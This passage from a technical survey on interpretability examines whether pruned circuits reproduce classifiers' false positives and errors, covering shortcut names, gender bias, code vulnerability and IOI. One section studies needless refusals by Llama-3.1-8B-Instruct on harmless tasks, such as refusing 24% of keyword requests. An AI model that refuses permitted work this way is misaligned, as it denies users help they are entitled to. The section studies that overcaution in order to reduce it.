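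These percentages measure accuracy, not the fraction of the gap recovered. A review changes the accuracy only if its gap crosses zero, so a path could move every gap a long way without changing the accuracy much. The same drop in accuracy could also come from different reviews. The test used only the bad actor, so it does not measure how much of a false positive the circuit reproduces.

The best evidence on false positives comes from an experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues, who switched off heads whose output strongly favoured one label. Among negative reviews with the good actor's name, the share called positive fell from 68% to 38%. Among those with the original names, it stayed at about 27%. The heads therefore account for roughly 30 of the 41 percentage points that the name had added. The rest may come from components outside the selected set, or from later heads that compensate for the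 missing ones.

The same heads can point to a suspicious word even when nobody knows what the shortcut is. To score a word, one multiplies the attention it receives from each label head by the label information that head would copy from it, then adds the results over the heads. In a negative review that ended "Rating: 4/10", the token "10" scored highest. A rating is a natural shortcut because it reveals the label without the rest of the review.

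### Gender in a classifier of professions

A circuit can help remove a false positive even when nobody has collected examples of it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained classifiers to tell nurses from professors by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. If "nurse" is the positive label, a female professor labelled a nurse is a false positive.

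The classifier is a single linear layer on top of a language model's averaged internal vectors. With two classes, the log-odds of "nurse" correspond to the gap between two logits. Marks and colleagues used the negative log-probability of the correct label as their metric instead of measuring that gap directly.

They drew the computation graph over features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few active features plus an error term for whatever the features miss. Their procedure, SHIFT, has four steps:

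1. Estimate how much setting each feature to zero would change the metric, and keep the features with the largest effects.
2. Have a person inspect each remaining feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear layer on the original data.

In Pythia-70M, the circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. One of the 55 responds to female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words such as "husband". The researchers kept a feature that responds to "RN" and "nurse". In Gemma-2-2B, they judged 43 of 46 features irrelevant.

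They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors. These are the percentages for Pythia:

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

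The paper does not report false positives separately, but one can calculate them because the four groups are equally large. For the original classifier, the first two columns imply an average accuracy of 24.5% on female professors and male nurses. The worst group's accuracy is 24.4%, so both groups must be close to that, and the classifier misclassified about three quarters of female professors as nurses. After SHIFT, the same calculation gives an error rate of either 24% or 7% for female professors, depending on which of the two groups is the worst. With retraining, their error rate is at most 11%.

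In Gemma, removing the features also damaged the classifier. Profession accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%. Retraining on the same biased data then raised it to 95.0%.

The circuit came entirely from biographies of male professors and female nurses, most of which the classifier gets right. It still contained the cause of the false positives, because the classifier also uses gender to reach the correct answers. In such cases, an investigator can prune on ordinary inputs, look for features that should not affect the classification, and predict the errors. This would not work if the false positive came from a component that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

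Removing random features is a weak control here. Between 55% and 88% of the features in the Pythia autoencoders were never active on a test batch of 512 tokens, so removing 55 random features would probably have very little effect on a biography. Removing random features that are active on biographies would be a fairer comparison.

SHIFT's performance also depends on the autoencoders. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reran it with autoencoders specialised for the subject matter, selecting features automatically instead of by human judgement, and raised accuracy on the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5%. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human with a language model and found a correlation of 0.81 between scores with and without the model's filter.

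*SAEBench* (2025) turned the procedure into an automated benchmark with the score

S = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

If the oracle is the classifier trained on balanced data, the Pythia result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. This formula resembles the recovered fraction F, but it measures how well a correction works, so a high score does not show that the circuit reproduces the original classifier. *Aligned Training* (2026) still uses the benchmark to compare autoencoders.

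### Vulnerable code and missing evidence

The first two studies found active signals that push a model towards the wrong answer. A false positive could also arise because a signal for the correct answer is missing. Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) propose such a mechanism for Gemma-2-2B in *Dissecting the Black Box*. They asked the model to classify 472 C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe, and half of the functions contained a real vulnerability.

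They compared each attention head's behaviour on vulnerable and safe code that the model had classified correctly:

I = (m_vulnerable − m_safe) + 0.5 · (H_safe − H_vulnerable)

Here m is the head's average maximum attention weight, and H is its average entropy, which is higher when attention is spread over many tokens. A negative I means the head focuses more sharply on safe code. The five top-ranked heads all had negative scores, and the top one, head 5.2, scored −0.49. Al Atiiq and colleagues conclude that the model mainly recognises signs of safety, such as boundary checks, and calls code vulnerable when it finds none. If so, safe code in an unfamiliar style would cause a false positive, but this is conjecture because they analysed only correct classifications.

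The study's interventions fit its account poorly. If a head signals safety, switching it off should make the model call more code vulnerable. Switching off head 0.2, one of the five, had the opposite effect. Accuracy on vulnerable functions fell from 100% to 61.5%, while accuracy on safe functions stayed at 95.1%. The study reports no such test for the top-ranked head.

Other results suggest that the model also detects vulnerability directly. Twenty neurons in layer 7 respond more strongly to vulnerable code, and setting them to zero cut accuracy on vulnerable functions to 50.6%. Replacing layer 11 with its average activation cut that accuracy to 6.0%. Function length could explain the attention scores more simply. If the vulnerable functions are longer, attention has more tokens to spread over, and the analysis does not control for length.

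The paper reports that its interventions changed labels, but it does not give the gap between two answer logits. It also describes the circuit as using 16.1% of the model's capacity. This figure is the share of probed nodes (1,597 of 9,944) that were active on one function with a buffer overflow. The researchers did not test whether those nodes could produce the answer on their own, so the figure is not the size of a pruned circuit.

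Even if Gemma does not work this way, another classifier might, and the possibility affects how one should prune. Suppose a model has a general tendency to answer "vulnerable", and one detector counteracts it when it sees a familiar safety check. Both functions in this invented example are safe:

| Contribution to the gap | Unfamiliar check | Familiar check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety detector | 0 | −4.0 |
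| Everything else | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Total | +1.5 | −2.5 |

The function with the unfamiliar check is the false positive, so it is the clean input, and the familiar function is the corrupted input. Replacing the detector's signal on the clean input with its signal on the corrupted one lowers the gap from +1.5 to −2.5, so pruning keeps the detector's edge. Everything else contributes the same on both inputs, so that edge can form the whole circuit. It recovers the full difference in the gap between the two inputs, even though the detector's signal on the false positive is zero.

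Under zero ablation, the search would replace the detector's zero output with another zero. The gap would not change, so the search would remove the edge and leave only the general tendency towards "vulnerable". A list of active nodes also omits the detector, because its output is zero. To represent an absent signal, a circuit needs a contrasting input on which the signal is present, and its description should state that the detector failed to respond.

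This false positive also needs a different remedy. The model would have to learn to recognise the unfamiliar check, so Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest training on more varied styles of safe code. Switching off the label heads reduced false positives in the film-review model, but switching off a detector that is already silent here would not fix this error and would cause more false positives elsewhere.

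### Needless refusals

Maskey, Dras and Naseem's *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) is the closest of the four to the Python example. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct harmless tasks, such as translating a sentence or listing its keywords, where the text sometimes contained sensitive wording. Refusing such a task is a false positive.

How often this happened depended on the task. The model refused 24% of requests for keywords but only 1.6% of requests to label parts of speech.

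To look for attention heads responsible for the refusals, Maskey and colleagues ran the model on a refused prompt, replaced one head's output at the last token position with its output from a prompt the model had answered, and checked whether the model still refused. Each of the three strongest heads, two in layer 29 and one in layer 30, changed the decision in 3 of 49 cases (6.1%). With so few cases, the true rate for each head could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

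This is good evidence that no single head's output at the last token is necessary for most of these refusals. It also counts against an AND gate, in which a refusal needs several such outputs at once.

However, a circuit with many small contributions could produce the same result. Suppose the gap towards refusing is +2.0 and eight heads each add 0.5 to it. Overwriting one head lowers the gap to 1.5, and the model still refuses. Overwriting five lowers it to −0.5, and the model complies. An experiment that overwrites one head at a time and records only the decision would score each head as zero, although together they determine the outcome. Backup heads would also hide the effect of a single patch, and the test would miss any head that acts at an earlier token.

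Measuring logits would help separate these possibilities. The study instead had GPT-4o judge whether each full response was a refusal, which works for refusals in free-form text but misses changes too small to alter the decision. One could patch heads singly and in groups, and compare the logits of a typical first word of a refusal and a typical first word of an answer. Steady small changes would suggest that the heads contribute additively, while a change that appears only when several heads are patched together would suggest backups.

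Interventions on the whole residual stream had much larger effects. Steering at layer 30 alone reduced needless refusals from 55% to about 18%, and a method with separate adjustments for each task eliminated them. But the residual stream at layer 30 contains the outputs of all earlier layers, so the steering result does not show that the refusals arise there. Maskey and colleagues suspect that the refusals come from distributed circuits that differ between tasks, but they acknowledge that their experiments do not identify these circuits.

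They have some independent evidence that tasks differ. For each task, they calculated the direction in activation space that separates refused from answered prompts. The best single direction captured only 46.9% of this set of directions in Llama, compared with 74.6% in Qwen2.5-7B and 67.3% in Gemma-3-4B, so the case for separate mechanisms is weaker in the latter two models. When pruning for needless refusals, it still makes sense to start with one task at a time, then test whether its circuit also works on another.

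### Which checks are missing

The table compares the studies with the main parts of the validation procedure described earlier.

| Check | Film reviews | Professions | Code | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the selected parts reproduce the error? | Partly, for the opposite error | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Does removing them reduce the error? | Yes | Yes | Not tested on errors | Rarely, one head at a time |
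| Is each selected part needed? | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Do random parts have less effect? | Not tested | Yes, but a weak control | Not tested | Not tested |

Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness and completeness on held-out sentences, but only for circuits that handle subject–verb agreement. For the profession classifier, they showed that the removed features matter, but not that the 67 features are sufficient. Al Atiiq and colleagues appear to have chosen and tested their neurons on the same collection of functions, without a held-out set.

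The film-review model would be the easiest one to prune. Replacing the good actor's name with a random name of equal length gives a matched corrupted prompt, and the two answer logits give the gap directly. The test set has about 5,000 negative reviews, so even the 44% error rate with Morgan Freeman would supply around 2,200 false positives, enough to prune on a few hundred and test on the rest. Because the researchers planted the name, they know what triggers the additional errors, which is rarely the case for false positives found in ordinary use.

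## Whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes

The film-review study compared accuracy, not individual mistakes. In a September 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues took circuits found by hand and by the standard algorithms, ran them on prompts that the model gets wrong, and counted how often each circuit gave the same wrong answer. On IOI, most of the circuits usually gave the right answer instead.

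### Scoring successes and errors separately

For each prompt there is a fixed list of candidate answers, and the model's choice is the candidate with the highest logit. If that choice differs from the correct answer, the prompt counts as an error. Zhang and colleagues then calculate two scores:

- Correct agreement is the share of the model's correct answers on which the circuit makes the same choice.
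- Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

If the model picks the wrong one of two candidate answers, a circuit that gives a different answer must be correct. When there are more than two candidates, the circuit's different answer may also be wrong, so Zhang and colleagues suggest additionally reporting how often the circuit gives any wrong answer, whether or not it matches the model's.

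The two scores have to be separate because errors are often rare. On IOI, a rule that always gives the correct name would agree with GPT-2 small on 99.1% of the prompts without reproducing any of the model's errors.

The study covers eight combinations of task and model:

| Task | Model | Candidates | Errors in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 2 names | 884 of 100,000 |
| Docstring | Four-layer attention-only model | 14 variable names | 3,536 of 10,000 |
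| ARC-Easy | Llama-3.1 8B | Answer letters | 91 of 1,188 |
| ARC-Easy | Gemma-2 2B | Answer letters | 261 of 1,188 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1 8B | Answer letters | 122 of 586 |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 2B | Answer letters | 237 of 586 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Answer letters | 271 of 586 |
| Subtraction | Llama-3.1 8B | Whole numbers from 0 to 99 | 56 of 1,000 |

The last six come from the MIB benchmark. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions. Zhang and colleagues left out two other MIB tasks because the models made only seven and five errors on them, too few to estimate error agreement.

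### Circuits that correct the model

These are the results for IOI. The first three columns of scores use mean ablation, and the agreement scores are percentages.

| Circuit | Size | F | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Error agreement, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5 | 15.2 | 40.6 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3 | 11.8 | 24.8 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1 | 41.7 | 51.4 |
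| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3 | 11.4 | 17.6 |

The hand-built circuit recovers almost all of the average logit difference, but it gives the right name on about 85% of the prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong. This makes it slightly more accurate than GPT-2, at about 99.4% versus 99.1%.

The training objective doesn't explain the problem, because all three automated methods minimised the KL divergence from GPT-2's own output, including its errors, and none rewarded correct answers. EAP-IG's circuit reproduces the most errors, but it contains a fifth of GPT-2's edges.

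Resample ablation raises error agreement for all four circuits, but it also lowers correct agreement, to about 91% for the hand-built circuit. Optimal ablation, which uses learned constants, doesn't help much. With it, the hand-built circuit reproduces only 10.0% of the errors and EAP-IG's circuit 44.0%.

Arithmetic may explain part of this. GPT-2's logit difference on IOI averages roughly 3.5 in favour of the right name, so a prompt with a difference of −0.5 is 4.0 below average. Suppose a circuit has the same average but reproduces only three quarters of each prompt's deviation from it. Its F is exactly 1, but its logit difference on this prompt is 3.5 − 3.0 = +0.5, so it gives the right name. To repeat the error, it would have to reproduce more than seven eighths of the deviation. A circuit pruned on all the harmless questions a classifier receives would have the same difficulty reproducing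 false positives, because the average gap on those questions is well below zero.

The Docstring model is wrong on 35% of prompts, and here one circuit did reproduce errors about as well as correct answers. EAP-IG's 500-edge circuit had an error agreement of 69.4% and a correct agreement of 65.6% under mean ablation, so it lost a third of the model's correct answers, and its F was only 0.651. The hand-built circuit and a 52-edge ACDC circuit had nearly perfect F values (1.017 and 0.990), but error agreements of only 35.8% and 37.2%. Choosing among these circuits by F would therefore mean rejecting the one that reproduces the most errors.

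The difference between the two agreement scores can also mislead. For the hand-built Docstring circuit, it shrinks from 41.3 to 8.2 points under resample ablation, almost entirely because correct agreement falls from 77.1% to 47.2%. Error agreement rises by only about three points.

### Whether the errors are just close calls

Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. If the wrong name leads by only 0.2 logits in GPT-2's output, a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the answer, just as it could reverse a correct answer with an equally small lead. So Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer whose lead over the runner-up was within 0.1 logits of the error's.

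On IOI, they found matching correct answers for 805 of the 884 errors. Under mean ablation, the hand-built circuit reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct answers but only 14.8% of the matched errors, so close calls explain very little of its failure to reproduce errors. They explain more for EAP-IG's circuit, whose agreement with the model on correct answers falls from 99.1% to 81.9% on the matched prompts. Its agreement on errors is 42.4%.

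On the science questions, close calls sometimes explain the entire difference. For Llama on ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 2% of the edges keeps 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the matched ones, below its error agreement of 54.9%. But for Gemma on ARC-Easy, differences of 15 to 21 points remain in circuits with 5%, 10% and 20% of the edges. MIB's distance score for the same task is 0.039, close to the ideal of zero, but 90% of the range it covers consists of circuits with more than 10% of the edges.

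Matching errors with correct answers that have the same lead does not rule out a general bias in the circuit. If the circuit adds one logit to the right name on every prompt, it will fix an error where the wrong name led by 0.5 but leave a correct answer with the same lead correct. Detecting this bias requires subtracting a constant from the right name's logit and counting how many errors return.

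### Attempts to recover the errors

An obvious remedy is to show the pruning algorithm more errors. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with ACDC on IOI, and measured the results under mean ablation:

| Prompts used for pruning | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 98.7% | 9.3% |
| Same prompts, with half of the total weight on errors | 91.0% | 37.0% |
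| 500 errors and 500 correct answers | 91.4% | 44.2% |

Both changes recover a substantial share of the errors, but they lose more correct answers than it seems because correct answers are so much more common. Over 100,000 prompts at GPT-2's error rate, the reweighted circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors and lose about 7,600 correct answers. It would give a wrong name on roughly 9,200 prompts, and GPT-2 would make the same mistake on only about 330 of them. A similar circuit for false positives would mostly produce false positives that the model doesn't.

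A circuit can fail to reproduce many of the model's errors even when the data used to find it contains many of them. Gemma gave wrong answers to 38.4% of the questions used to find its ARC-Challenge circuit. With 1% of the model's edges, that circuit reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers but only 54.4% of the errors.

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the ablated signals with values from prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong, and error agreement on IOI went up. But adding a constant to the logit of the subject's name, the wrong answer, reproduced at least as many errors and lost about as many correct answers. The new replacement values may therefore have done little more than make the circuit favour the subject's name. The constant had a slight advantage because the researchers set it using correct answers from the evaluation data.

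For Qwen on ARC-Challenge, using a separate constant for each candidate answer raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3% on 169 held-out questions. This helps if the goal is only to predict the model's answers. But the constants are the same for every question, so they can't show what in a particular question causes the mistake.

### Adding heads back to the IOI circuit

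The most successful repair started with the hand-built IOI circuit and added to it. The units were single attention heads at single token positions, such as head 0.3 at the position of the indirect object. There were 3,574 possible additions. The search worked as follows:

1. Use gradients to estimate which omitted heads would help reproduce the errors without changing the correct answers.
2. Test the four most promising additions exactly, alone and in pairs, along with larger groups of 4, 8 and 16.
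3. Keep the option with the best score, try removing earlier additions, and repeat.
4. Choose a circuit on separate validation prompts, then delete every addition that it can do without.

The score in step 3 was

J = error agreement − 8 · max(0, loss of correct agreement − 0.005) − λ · (number of added outputs)

The second term does not penalise the circuit for losing up to half a percentage point of correct agreement, but it penalises further losses heavily. The third term keeps the extension small. The training set contained 42,584 prompts with 463 errors.

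The final circuit had 63 additions. Zhang and colleagues froze it and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which GPT-2 gets wrong:

| Circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 99.34% | 14.22% |
| Hand-built, plus a constant for the subject's name | 98.93% | 20.44% |
| Hand-built, plus random additions of the same structure | – | 29.33% (median) |
| Hand-built, plus the 63 selected additions | 98.93% | 75.11% |

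The researchers set the constant so that correct agreement would match that of the extended circuit. The constant recovered few errors, so the extension does more than tilt the output towards the subject. Random additions reproduced between 17.33% and 41.33% of the errors, so making the circuit larger helps by itself, but even the best random extension reproduced far fewer errors than the selected one.

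The extension reproduces 137 more errors but loses 106 correct answers. Under resample ablation, which the search did not use, it raises error agreement from 40.89% to 60.89% and correct agreement from 91.41% to 97.67%. This is good evidence that the added heads aren't only compensating for the averages used in mean ablation.

However, the extended circuit matches GPT-2 less closely than the 75% figure suggests. It gives the wrong name on about 445 of the 26,000 prompts, and only 169 of these are GPT-2's errors. On another 5,200 new prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point the search was supposed to allow.

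The extension also more than triples the circuit, from 26 heads at particular positions to 89. So the smallest circuit that performs IOI well is a poor guide to how much of GPT-2 is needed to explain its mistakes. The count of 89 is also incomplete because it leaves out the MLPs, which again stay active.

### How the omitted heads change the answer

Zhang and colleagues then traced the 137 newly reproduced errors and found two computations that the hand-built circuit leaves out. In one of these errors, GPT-2 completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney" instead of "Sara".

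The first involves the object, here "bone". Some of the restored heads pass on information about the object, which changes what the S-inhibition heads read at the second "Courtney". The S-inhibition heads then fail to steer the name movers away from the subject, so the name movers copy it.

To test this route, the researchers took only the change in what the S-inhibition heads read at the second mention of the subject. They inserted it into the name movers' queries in the hand-built circuit, but not into their keys or values. The circuit then gave GPT-2's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.

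They also replaced what the added heads read from the object with what those heads would read if the object were "snack". This restored the right name on 107 prompts. When they held the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts largely through the S-inhibition heads, but the other 39 corrections must have come about another way. Nobody has identified which property of the object matters.

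The second computation starts at the correct name. Five heads in the first layer change how GPT-2 represents that name, and MLPs transform the result further. This makes the ordinary name movers attend to the correct name less. It also makes the negative name movers, which suppress the name they attend to, attend to it more. Both effects favour the subject. When the researchers gave the hand-built circuit only the changed keys at the correct name's position, it reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Changing the keys at other positions reproduced none.

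The two results add up to more than 137, so on at least 18 prompts either change is enough by itself. In the most common case, the heads that produce the wrong answer were already in the hand-built circuit and only lacked some of their input. A pruned circuit might likewise contain the heads that produce a "yes" but fail to reproduce a false positive because it lacks a weak signal that makes them do so on particular questions.

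This account covers only errors that the extended circuit had already reproduced. The other 56 of the 225 remain unexplained.

### The object word in other studies

There is some independent evidence that the object matters. The romantic objects that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed also appear in most of their ten worst cases with matched corrupted prompts. The object was a kiss in four cases, a necklace in three, a basketball in two and a ring in one. But GPT-2 gave the right name in all ten cases while the circuit got it wrong, so the parts of GPT-2 left out of the circuit may prevent some errors as well as cause others. The object is probably not the whole explanation, because all ten prompts also share the phrase "had a lot of fun at".

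In the preprint *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found a much larger effect of the object. GPT-2 failed on 42 of 45 prompts in which someone gives "the keys" and on 19 of 255 prompts with other objects. They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that were more active on failures. The top one responds to text about cryptographic keys, and its average activation was about 56 times higher on failures than on successes.

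The cryptographic feature mostly indicates that the word "keys" is present, so its activity doesn't show that GPT-2 confuses door keys with encryption keys. Removing the feature didn't help, and accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis with five random seeds, the feature ranked first only once, while the failure rate on "keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%. A feature that is active on false positives and inactive elsewhere could be just as misleading, so researchers have to intervene on it before calling it a cause.

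Their overall failure rate of 20% is not comparable with the 884 errors in 100,000. They let GPT-2 generate text freely and counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, whereas Zhang and colleagues only compare the two names. For example, GPT-2 may continue "gave the keys to" with "the", which counts as a failure by the first standard but not necessarily as an error by the second. "Keys" is also not one of the eight objects in the data that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used.

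### Explaining errors with a circuit found on successes

A circuit found only on correct answers can still help explain mistakes. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four language models whether worked solutions to simple sums were valid. If "valid" is the positive answer, a model produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong solution.

They used EAP with the difference between the "valid" and "invalid" logits, the same kind of gap studied here. Between 100 and 900 edges were enough to bring faithfulness to between 99% and 101%. However, they kept only pairs of prompts on which the model accepted the correct solution and rejected the wrong one. For the weakest model, this filter removed about 40% of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, a circuit can have perfect faithfulness without reproducing any of the model's errors.

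The circuits nevertheless suggested why the models miss errors. They rely on what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, which check whether the numbers in a solution agree with each other. In "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", the two results agree, so the heads detect no error. The models compute the correct sum, but mostly in layers after the ones that check the solution. Adding activations from higher layers to lower ones made the models much better at detecting errors. This result is stronger evidence about the false positives than the faithfulness score is.

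Errors don't always have such a distinct cause. According to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Llama3-8B does arithmetic with many neurons that each apply a rough rule, such as responding when the first number is even. The researchers compared 50 correct answers with 50 incorrect ones and expected fewer relevant neurons behind the mistakes. They found more on average, but together these neurons supported the correct answer slightly less. This is weak evidence because the sample and the difference are both small. If the result holds, though, a circuit that keeps only the strongest neurons could easily change the model's errors.

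### A procedure for false positives

Zhang and colleagues tested eight settings, none of which is a yes-or-no classifier. They repaired one circuit on one task, and the repair involves only attention heads and depends on a particular search. They don't claim a general method for recovering errors, and they treat error agreement as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

The procedure below is therefore an inference from their results and from the methods described earlier. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

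1. Run the model on a large set of harmless questions and separate the false positives from the questions it clears. Fix these groups before pruning. If the model wrongly flags 1% of harmless questions, one needs about 70,000 questions to get 500 false positives for pruning and 200 for the final test. With 200, an error agreement of 75% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With 20, the margin would be about 19 points.

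2. Match each false positive with a question that the model clears and that has similar wording. For the final test, also match on the size of the gap, so that a false positive at +0.5 has a cleared question near −0.5 for comparison.

3. Prune with the squared-difference loss suggested earlier for Edge Pruning, but average the two groups separately:

   L = w · (average of [g_circuit − g_model]² over false positives) + (1 − w) · (average of the same quantity over cleared questions) + sparsity penalty

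The weight w controls how much the rarer group matters. The IOI results suggest that w = 0.5 could lose many correct answers, so it is worth trying several values and using validation questions to choose one.

4. Report error agreement on the false positives and correct agreement on the cleared questions at several circuit sizes. Also calculate what share of the circuit's false alarms are the model's own, at the rate at which false positives really occur.

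5. Compare the circuit with random ones and with a constant bias, as described below.

6. Trace the route. Replace the suspected trigger word, check whether the circuit and the full model both change their answers, and patch one connection at a time to find out where the signal enters.

If pruning discards the weak signals behind the false positives, one can also build the circuit by adding edges, as Zhang and colleagues do. One would start with a circuit for cleared questions and add edges until it also reproduces the false positives.

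The random circuits in step 5 should match the pruned circuit in the types of component they connect, not only in size. The preprint *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports that MLP blocks make up about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit, so a random selection would consist almost entirely of attention heads. It also reports that removing a circuit made of whole heads and MLPs often did little more damage to its own task than removing another task's circuit. For circuits found with EAP-IG, the average difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. A circuit for an unrelated yes-or-no question is therefore another control to include. If removing it stops the false alarms just as well, the effect is not specific to the circuit found for them.

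The constant-bias comparison starts with a circuit pruned only on cleared questions and adds the same amount to its "yes" logit on every question. It increases this amount until the circuit's correct agreement falls to the candidate circuit's, then compares how many false positives each circuit reproduces.

Suppose the candidate reproduces 70% of the false positives and 97% of the correct answers. If the circuit with the constant reproduces 65% of the false positives and the same 97% of the correct answers, a general tendency to answer "yes" could explain most of the false positives the candidate reproduces. If the circuit with the constant reproduces only 25% of the false positives, the candidate's edges must also help determine which harmless questions the model flags.
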